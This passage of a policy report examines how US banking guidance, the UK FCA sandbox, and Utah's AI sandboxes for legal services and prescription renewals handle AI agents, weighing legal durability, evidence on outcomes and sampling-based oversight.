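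GAO has since applied the Act to an even less formal document, a Commerce Department press release announcing the end of the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and models. In a decision that congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Congressional Record of 18 May, GAO held that the press release was itself a rule. An agency therefore can't avoid the Act by announcing a change informally.

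The Act makes guidance easier to overturn, but mostly when both houses of Congress and the president agree. The president's appointees could often withdraw the guidance themselves then, so a resolution is mainly useful for stopping a later administration from reissuing it.

### The 2026 replacement leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their model-risk guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

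The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but presents them as sound practice that each bank can adapt. It also defines a model more narrowly. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The rules cited in the accompanying footnote already included this position in 2021, though Orrick treats it as a notable change.

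Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI. At a large bank, it would apply to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to an agent that collects their documents and decides which loan to offer.

The agencies had a reasonable case for the exclusion. The 2011 guidance covered only methods with quantitative output, so it was a poor fit for an agent that sends emails and moves money. Validation also works best on a model that stays the same long enough for staff to compare its estimates with results. But rapid changes in models are a better argument against detailed requirements than against general principles. It would make sense to require independent testing before an agent handles customers' money, whichever model it runs on.

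The same footnote still directs banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The summary in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) omits this instruction. Regulators can also act if poor risk management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) likewise argues that banks must face these risks without waiting for guidance. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

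However, examiners may find it harder to act on the answers. The OCC has revised its policy on matters requiring attention to reflect a new joint rule, and now focuses on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked regulators to scrap such limits because of AI-related risks.

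### Criticism, and what has filled the gap

The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for language models but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. Its best argument concerns chains of agents. Suppose one agent reads an applicant's payslips, another sets a credit limit and a third opens the account. If the first misreads a monthly salary as a weekly one, the others may act on the error before anyone notices. Under SR 11-7, a bank would have named an owner and an independent validator for each model, but no joint federal guidance now explains who should be responsible for the whole chain.

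State officials have moved in the opposite direction from federal agencies. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the agencies' approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The state bank regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so these materials could reach more banks than any OCC document.

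The federal agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July an article by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier, similar request from five agencies, which included questions on how banks managed the risks of AI.

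On 4 November, less than seven months after the exclusion, the OCC acted alone and published a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The consequences of failure are a better test than technical sophistication, and this test doesn't go out of date when a bank changes models.

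Under the framework, a bank may record an agent's purpose, the data it can reach, what it can do and when a person must step in, and may update this record after a material change. The bank may also plan for outside agents that use its customer channels, such as a customer's own shopping assistant. Its wording is almost all "may" and "could", and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. The published summaries include no rule on who pays when an agent sends money by mistake.

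### Issuing and reversing guidance

If the federal agencies wanted to settle that question quickly, they could publish guidance that a bank should refund a customer whose AI agent spends more than the limit the customer set. US courts have developed several doctrines that would affect how long this guidance lasted.

The guidance would be easy to issue because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require public comment for interpretive rules or for general statements of policy, which announce how an agency intends to use its discretion. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), GAO classified bank guidance on risky corporate loans as a general statement of policy.

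*Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) makes guidance easy to reverse. The Labor Department said in 2006 that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then said in 2010 that they were, without taking public comment on the change. An appeals court held that an agency had to take comments before substantially changing a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an agency that can issue an interpretation without public comment can also replace it that way. A new administration could therefore drop the refund guidance as quickly as its predecessor issued it. The CFPB dropped 67 guidance documents this way in 2025.

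However, the Court said that an agency must justify a change more fully if the change contradicts earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old position.

### How much weight courts give it

Courts can also ignore guidance they find unconvincing. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. These factors give it what the Court called "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Guidance that changes with each administration may therefore carry less weight because it is inconsistent.

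In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling weakened formal rules more than guidance, because courts had generally denied *Chevron* deference to informal documents since 2001. A full rulemaking now gives an agency's reading of the law less protection than it did before, although a rule still binds people where Congress has given the agency power to make one.

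In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued over unwanted faxes, and the Federal Communications Commission then ruled in a formal order that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The lower courts treated the order as binding. The Supreme Court held that a trial court in such a case must interpret the law itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. If a formal order doesn't bind the court, a guidance note won't either. A bank that followed the refund guidance exactly could still lose to a customer who argued that the law entitled her to more.

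### When guidance counts as an unlawful rule

*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) is the largest threat to firm guidance. The Environmental Protection Agency had issued guidance on how often factories and power stations should monitor their emissions. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it created no rights or obligations, but the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck it down because the agency's staff and state officials treated it as settled. If an agency bases its decisions in the field on a document, or leads companies to believe that they must comply, the document is binding in practice and needs public comment.

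SR 11-7 might have failed this test. It addressed "all banks", and examiners applied it more strictly than its terms suggested. But no court appears to have struck it down. The guidance may have lasted partly because the banks with the best grounds to challenge it would have had to sue the agency that examined them every year, over criticisms that were mostly confidential.

The same court was more lenient in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), which also concerned environmental guidance. It gave most weight to a document's actual legal effect, and upheld guidance that officials were free to depart from, even though mining companies felt pressure to follow it. The Fifth Circuit was stricter in *Phillips Petroleum v. Johnson* (1994). It held that an unpublished paper on valuing gas products for royalties was a rule that needed public comment, because the new method would substantially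 affect the industry.

A court may also treat guidance as a new rule if it sets an exact number. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a dealer in lions and tigers had built a six-foot fence around his property. The department's regulation required sound enclosures, and an internal memo interpreted this as a fence of at least eight feet. The court agreed that eight feet might be sensible, but held that no one could arrive at that figure by interpreting the word "sound". The department had therefore made a new rule and needed to take public comments on it. Guidance that required human approval for every agent payment above $500 would face the same objection.

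### Companies that relied on the old position

Fair notice protects companies from some unexpected liability. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Labor Department argued for the first time in court briefs that drug companies owed their sales representatives overtime pay. The Supreme Court refused to defer to this view, partly because it would have exposed the companies to large bills for conduct that the department had never objected to. If the banking agencies withdrew the refund guidance and adopted stricter terms, they would struggle to penalise a bank for having followed the earlier version.

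An agency can also find it harder to withdraw guidance that companies have relied on, as the PredictIt case showed for a no-action letter. But vague guidance gives companies little to rely on. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), e-cigarette makers argued that the Food and Drug Administration had told them in guidance what evidence to submit and then rejected their products under different standards. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency's decisions on scientific evidence were consistent enough with its earlier statements. It confirmed that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider any reliance on the old position, but the companies first had to show that the position had changed.

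Fair notice therefore makes guidance somewhat harder to reverse, especially for past conduct. As with no-action letters, companies get much less protection against private claims.

### How firm guidance on agents can be

The banking agencies could draft the refund guidance in a mild or a firm version. The mild version would say that banks "may consider" how to handle payments that exceed a customer's limit. It would probably survive any lawsuit, but a bank that makes customers bear the loss could keep doing so. Under the firm version, examiners would expect a full refund within ten days. This would make full refunds the default at most large banks, but a bank or trade association could argue under *Appalachian Power* that the guidance was an unlawful rule, and under *Hoctor* that the agencies had chosen the ten-day limit arbitrarily.

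Guidance can be firm with less risk if it interprets a law that already settles the point. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic payments, and the CFPB writes the detailed rules. The bureau could interpret "unauthorised" to include a payment by an AI agent that exceeds the limit the customer set. The Act also protects companies from liability under the Act for following the bureau's interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. But this reading of "unauthorised" is open to dispute, because the current rules generally exclude from the term payments by a person to whom the customer gave access to the account, and it is unclear whether software counts as such a person.

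Bank guidance also depends on examiners, which makes SR 11-7 a poor model for agents outside banking. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. No bank examiner visits companies such as Perplexity to ask how they test their agents, so guidance addressed to them would have to work through the threat of a lawsuit or through the banks and card networks they depend on.

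The agencies could also publish guidance now and propose a binding rule with the same terms. The guidance would influence the first products while the agencies took comments on the exact figures, and the final rule would be harder for a later administration to drop than the guidance. A challenger might cite the proposal as proof that the guidance had needed public comment, so the agencies would have to leave banks free to use other methods until the rule took effect.

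## The UK financial sandbox: what ten years of results show

Regulators learn little about customers' losses by publishing guidance. They could learn more from a sandbox, because companies report on their trials with real customers. The FCA opened the first one for financial firms in 2016 and says more than 95 other regulators have since copied it. Participants have tended to raise money and stay in business. Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from the sandbox, and there is little evidence on whether customers gained.

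### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five entry tests. The product must fall within the regulator's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test it and need the sandbox to do so. Having a large compliance team or a dedicated FCA supervisor counts against an applicant, since the firm can get answers elsewhere. A big AI company could therefore find it hard to show a need, although the FCA has admitted large banks such as HSBC. By the end of 2023, the regulator had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%.

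Firms can apply at any time. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives a target of two to three weeks for a first check and another eight to twelve weeks for a decision by a panel of senior staff. Accepted firms spend about four weeks preparing, then usually test for about six months. A firm could therefore finish its test nine or ten months after applying, plus any time it needs to get a licence.

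A firm that carries out a regulated activity during a UK sandbox test still needs authorisation, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*. This authorisation is usually restricted, with legally binding limits on things like how many customers the firm can serve. The FCA can explain how its rules apply to the test or waive one that is too burdensome, but it can't waive national or international law. Some firms get only an "informal steer", an early view that the FCA may later change and that firms follow at their own risk.

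If neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, the FCA can promise not to take enforcement action. Like the US no-action letters to Phantom and Upstart, this promise doesn't limit customers' claims, but it lasts only as long as the test.

Every firm needs a plan for ending its test early with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend her 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. In many tests of money transfers through digital currencies, firms had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

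One firm in the 2017 report was testing automated financial advice. Its software sent customers advice immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed it was suitable. The same method could suit an agent that pays bills. The agent would prepare each payment and an employee would check it before any money moved, so the firm could count the agent's mistakes without customers losing money.

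At the end of the test, the firm sends the FCA a report and can apply to have the restrictions on its licence removed. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business models significantly before launching more widely. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

The sandbox doesn't suit every product. Some start-ups wanted to issue insurance themselves but could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small trial. Banks refused to open accounts for others. Nine of the first 50 firms the FCA accepted never tested, in some cases because they could not secure a partner. A start-up whose agent needs access to customers' bank accounts could face similar problems.

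### What the FCA has counted

In its early reviews, the FCA mostly counted the firms that progressed through the sandbox. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch when the FCA published its 2017 report.

According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), six of the 15 start-ups in that cohort had together raised more than £135 million in equity. The FCA also took about 60% of the usual time to decide licence applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox. But this comparison leaves out the weeks of help those firms received before they applied, so the true saving is smaller.

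The 2019 review also found that, about two years on, 76% of the first cohort's firms were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of rejected applicants. The FCA wrote that it could not know how each firm would have done without help. It planned to collect more information and track firms for longer so that it could compare them with similar firms outside the programme.

The FCA's headline figure still lacks such a comparison seven years later. In November, the FCA (2026) reported that around 71% of all firms that had taken part in the sandbox were still active in September. It called the finding preliminary and gave no figure for rejected applicants or other start-ups. It is also still checking whether the firms' original products have survived, since a company can stay in business after dropping the product it tested.

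Survival rates vary considerably between cohorts. The trade publication AltFi found earlier that 22% of sandbox fintechs had closed, including nine of the 24 in the second cohort, according to eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*. Many start-ups fail, so these closures are not evidence against the sandbox, but they do show that the first cohort's results may not be typical.

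### How selection can look like success

A regulator that picks promising firms will see them do well even if it gives them no useful help. Suppose 100 start-ups apply to a sandbox, 40 with strong products and 60 with weak ones. Half of the strong firms and a tenth of the weak ones will raise money within a year, whether or not they get in. The regulator admits 30 firms and is fairly good at spotting strong products.

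| | Strong firms | Weak firms | Firms that raise money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 admitted | 20 | 10 | 11 | 37% |
| 70 rejected | 20 | 50 | 15 | 21% |

The admitted firms are about 70% more likely to raise money, but the sandbox has done nothing for them.

The FCA's comparison of 76% with 57% has the same weakness. Although the regulator says it doesn't consider whether an applicant is likely to make a profit, it looks for a clear business plan, enough resources for the test, and partners who are ready or soon will be. Firms that have all this are more likely to survive even without the sandbox.

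Choosing at random among qualified applicants would solve the problem, because the admitted and rejected firms would then be alike on average. The FCA doesn't do this, so researchers have had to look for other fair comparisons.

### Does the sandbox help firms raise money?

The best-known study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), compares the funding of firms already in the sandbox with that of firms that entered later. Firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. In early 2017, for example, a firm from the first cohort was already in the sandbox, while another would not enter until December. The FCA eventually accepted both, so its selection of firms can't explain a difference in their funding.

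The researchers used a database of investment deals to follow 56 sandbox firms from 2014 to mid-2019. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, their summary on VoxEU, reports that a firm's chance of raising money in any quarter rose from about 6.1% before entry to 9.2% after. The researchers also estimated that firms raised about 15% more money, an increase of $700,000 for an average deal.

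They then compared 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other respects. The estimate was again about 15%. This second comparison does less to rule out selection effects, because databases record a firm's age but not the quality of its ideas.

The 15% figure is less reliable than the estimated change in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Cornelli and colleagues dealt with this by adding one to each amount and taking the logarithm. The estimate therefore combines the effects of more frequent deals and larger ones, and its size depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars. But they also found a positive effect using other statistical methods.

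Investors seem to have treated entry as a sign that a firm was sound or could get its licence. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors find hard to judge, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help from the FCA. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), reports that entry also increased firms' survival and patenting.

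Comparing early with late entrants can also mislead because of when firms enter. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, which is often when they need money to launch, so their funding could rise around the time of entry even if the sandbox did nothing. The researchers found no sign that firms' funding was already pulling ahead before they entered, and a firm's cohort had little to do with its age or other recorded characteristics. These checks weaken the objection but can't fully answer it, because a firm may become ready just as it enters.

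Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. To separate "screening" (better companies get in) from "momentum" (companies do better after entry), they matched each sandbox company with one high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. This gave them 38 pairs for the funding analysis.

They found some evidence of screening. The sandbox companies raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the others. In a slightly larger sample, they also had about twice as many employees on average. But the researchers found no significant momentum. Sandbox companies had raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and did so in 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison of early and late entrants, like the one Cornelli and colleagues made, gave the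 same result.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had so few companies that the margin of error on their estimate of momentum runs from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six. The three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. The sandbox plausibly gives firms a modest boost in funding, but the evidence does not establish it. Most of the boost that Cornelli and colleagues found came in the first year, and it faded after about two.

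### Effects on other companies

Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on companies outside the sandbox. A sandbox firm could make it easier for others to follow, for instance by showing that the FCA accepts a certain kind of online check on investors. It could also make it harder for other companies to raise money, if investors moved their money to the firms the FCA had chosen.

The researchers found signs of a benefit. More start-ups appeared in an industry in the second and third quarters after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox, and more companies there raised money in the fourth. The researchers left sandbox companies out of these counts and allowed for lasting differences between industries.

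This is useful but not strong evidence that the sandbox doesn't simply move money from some firms to others. The researchers looked at both new companies and funding in nine quarters around each entry, and only a few results were statistically significant. With that many tests, one or two could be significant by chance. Applications may also come from industries that entrepreneurs already expect to grow, in which case the new companies would have appeared anyway.

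### Does the public gain?

Law professor Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), accepts that firms benefit from taking part. But she objects that researchers have measured funding and patents, which don't show whether customers are better off or regulation has improved. For example, a firm can raise millions for a product that harms its customers.

Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing rules have no reason to apply, and neither do firms that believe the rules don't cover them. This is a serious problem for governing AI agents, because the maker of a general-purpose agent can say that it sells software, not financial services, and never apply to a financial sandbox. Allen adds that officials may start to want their chosen firms to succeed, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

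Her evidence includes a study of Canadian crypto sandboxes by the law professor Doug Sarro. He found that securities regulators kept trading platforms on special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. When a risk had no obvious parallel in traditional finance, the regulators tended to act only after customers had suffered serious harm.

Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report, which Allen cites, said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The report, written for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions that came up in sandboxes without a live test, for instance through an office that advises firms. Allen infers that the advice may matter more to firms than any relaxation of the rules. The finding that chief executives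 with legal experience gained less from the UK sandbox fits this view.

Defenders reply that sandboxes protect consumers as well as help firms. Allen quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who argues that an AI sandbox lets regulators find risks in a controlled setting and adjust to new technology far faster than legislators can. He contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which legislators first drafted before ChatGPT existed. These arguments give good reason to expect benefits but don't measure them.

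The FCA does have some results for consumers from individual tests. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules. Customers who used the rules saved around 30% more than in the same month a year earlier, and around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency, and its best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

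The HSBC trial is good evidence about one product because it had a comparison group. It does not show that the typical sandbox product helps customers, because the FCA chose which tests to describe. It also does not show that customers would have missed out without the sandbox, since HSBC could probably have run a similar trial on its own.

Allen is right about the gap in the evidence. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. Her criticism that sandboxes roll back protections is a better argument against sandboxes that suspend laws than against the FCA's, whose participants mostly need a licence and stay liable to their customers.

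The FCA could fill much of the gap with information it already asks for, since every firm has to submit a report on its test. For each cohort, it could publish how many customers took part, how many complained and how much money customers lost, without naming anyone. It could then track the same figures for firms that left the sandbox and for similar firms that never entered.

### Utah's count of complaints

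A sandbox for legal services in Utah shows that regulators can collect such figures. The state's Supreme Court opened it in August 2020, separately from Utah's later trial of automated prescriptions. Companies could do things that the rules for lawyers normally forbid, such as giving legal advice through software or letting non-lawyers own part of a law firm.

In return, participants had to report regularly how many services they had provided and what complaints they had received. Officials looked for cases where a customer had got the wrong legal result, lost a right through bad advice or paid for a service she didn't need. The programme's reports showed roughly one complaint about such harm for every several thousand services.

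That is a low rate, and the FCA has published nothing comparable for its sandbox. But complaints are an incomplete measure, because a customer whose will is invalid may never find out. The rate is also hard to interpret because ordinary law firms don't report the same figure.

The court planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years. It later limited entry to companies that could show they would reach people with little access to legal help. The number of participants fell from a peak of about 40 to about a dozen by 2025. A low complaint rate was therefore not enough to persuade the court to open the market more widely, but it gave both sides of the argument evidence of a kind that supporters and critics of the UK sandbox still lack.

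### Sandboxes for AI agents

AI is now the most common technology in applications to the FCA's sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways. According to the FCA, 37% of applications to the two services involved AI this year, up from 31% in 2025, and 64% of all the proposed products had a retail element. The FCA does not say how many of the AI products are agents, how many it accepted or how they performed.

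The FCA also runs a Supercharged Sandbox, which it launched in 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia. It is for firms still experimenting with AI, so it gives them computing power, data and technical help instead of a trial with live customers. The first cohort started that autumn, and the second has 21 organisations. Anthropic supplies AI models to the programme.

This could help small firms considerably, since computing power and good test data are expensive. But involving a model supplier carries a risk, because a firm that builds its prototype around one company's models may find it costly to switch later. The programme could therefore help determine which models British financial agents run on. The FCA could reduce this risk by asking firms to test their agents on at least two suppliers' models.

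Hong Kong has a sandbox specifically for agentic AI, with 36 use cases. It follows a generative AI sandbox that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, started in 2024. The use cases show that firms are interested, but one firm can have several, and their number doesn't measure how often the agents make mistakes.

Nobody appears to have studied the outcomes of the Supercharged Sandbox or Hong Kong's agentic sandbox yet, and the organisers do not appear to have published error rates, complaints or customers' losses. This is understandable for such new programmes, provided that firms are recording these figures as they test.

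Testing agents across borders will be harder still. In 2020 an international network of regulators that the FCA helped to found invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run another round.

Small trials can also miss rare errors. Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong person once in every 5,000 payments. If 200 customers each made ten payments in a sandbox test, there is about a 67% chance that the mistake would never occur, and the firm could truthfully report that its agent had made no such error. With a million customers making ten payments each, the same agent would send about 2,000 payments to the wrong person.

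The firm would need to test about 15,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. It could run that many cheaply in a simulation, and a programme like the Supercharged Sandbox could be most useful for this. But simulated customers may not give the vague instructions that real ones do, and simulated fraudsters may be less inventive. A sensible trial would therefore start with a large simulation, move to a small number of real customers with a strict cap on each payment, and keep counting mistakes after the agent leaves the sandbox.

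## Utah's trial of an AI agent that renews prescriptions

Utah announced an agreement on 6 January 2026 that lets the start-up Doctronic test software that renews prescriptions. The software is eventually meant to act without a doctor approving each renewal, but in August doctors were still checking every one. A mistake with medicine can be impossible to undo, whereas a bank can usually refund a payment that an AI agent sends by mistake. Utah set its terms before the product launched, unlike the US regulators of Robinhood and Upstart, and has already tightened them.

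### What Utah can waive

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it grant "regulatory mitigation", which is temporary relief from state rules for a company testing AI. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, which for doctors and pharmacists is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term of relief can last up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

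Both agencies signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, though the published text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). In it, the Division promises not to punish the company for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a prescription renewal. The agreement also relaxes parts of the state's telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

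The Division also promises not to discipline a doctor for relying on the software if the doctor's name appears on the renewal but the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient. This promise is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched".

The relief works much like a no-action letter, except that the head of the agency signs it. It covered 12 months, so it was due to end in late October 2026 unless the office extended it. The office does not appear to have announced a decision.

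### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for several years and has no refills left. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name is hers. It then queries Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If the records show a newer prescription at a different dose, a doctor takes over.

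Next, a chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't change the dose or start a new drug, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal costs $4, and a patient who is refused one gets a free video consultation, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

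For now, a doctor checks the AI's recommendation before the order goes to the patient's pharmacy. The order carries a licensed doctor's name and a label identifying it as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

A critic points out in Drug Topics (2026) that the software can't measure a patient's blood pressure, although a pharmacist could. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient has collected but not her doctor's later decisions. If her doctor told her to stop taking lisinopril and she forgets to mention it, the software may never receive that information.

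### Which drugs, and how many checks

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances. The office says the list also leaves out injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and doctors usually monitor patients on both with blood tests.

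Doctors' checks become lighter over three phases. In phase one, they review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, they review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software but sets no minimum. It also relies on small samples. If the software recommended a dangerous renewal once in every 500 requests, there would be about a 61% chance that none appeared among the first 250. Over all 1,250 requests, that chance falls to about 8%, so doctors would probably discover the problem, but quite possibly after a patient had taken the pills.

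The office has since improved this term. Doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. If the groups match the published list, which has at least nine classes of drug, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, and the chance of missing the one-in-500 error will fall to about 1%. Doctors would still have only 250 prescriptions in which to catch an error specific to blood thinners.

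It is unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them, whereas the signed agreement requires a review of every one. The office should publish the current rule, since a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals would leave 900 that no doctor had seen.

### Reporting and termination

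Doctronic must report to the office every month on how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, what users complained about and any harm the company learns of. It also submits a random selection of cases with names removed. These reporting terms are stronger than those the CFTC staff set for Phantom, but the reports may still miss serious harm, because patients who paid a website $4 may not think to tell it if they end up in hospital.

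Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Participants gain no property right by taking part, so Utah could probably close this trial more easily than CFTC staff could close PredictIt. Doctronic can't advertise the agreement without the office's approval, which is a sensible precaution given how Upstart used the CFPB's name.

### What the results show

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its doctors disagreed with the software and rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

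The state then released results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. The office welcomed this caution in a new system.

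A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Counting approval by either doctor, agreement rose to 97%, Fierce Healthcare reports. The second review could raise the rate but not lower it, because it excluded renewals the first doctor had approved. A fairer test would also send some of those to a second doctor.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask a question whose answer would have ruled out a renewal, they could easily approve it. The state has started an independent review, which could catch such mistakes by comparing the chatbot's notes with patients' full medical records.

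Published accounts of the results don't give the total number of renewals, so outsiders can't tell how many cases make up the 9% in which doctors wanted more information. There is also no published complaint rate like the one from Utah's legal-services sandbox. The office has mentioned only customer support inquiries unrelated to safety.

There is also little evidence of benefit. Three months into the trial, the office had anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages, and it planned to measure outcomes later. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but repeat use doesn't show whether patients miss fewer doses.

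Before the trial, Doctronic cited a study in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors, and the cases came from urgent care, where patients usually have a new problem. The study was therefore weak evidence about renewing long-term medicines.

### Objections from doctors, and the state's replies

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works.

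The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was "participating in the process as designed" (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

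The state was right that a suspension would have prevented little harm while doctors were checking everything, but it had no good reason to leave the board out. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board and now shows it new proposals before approving them.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, objects mainly to the later phases. It argues that the software's agreement with doctors does not by itself prove it is safe, and that reviewers may come to trust it too much. The College wants independent evidence before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval. This condition is reasonable, and the state could adopt it without stopping the trial.

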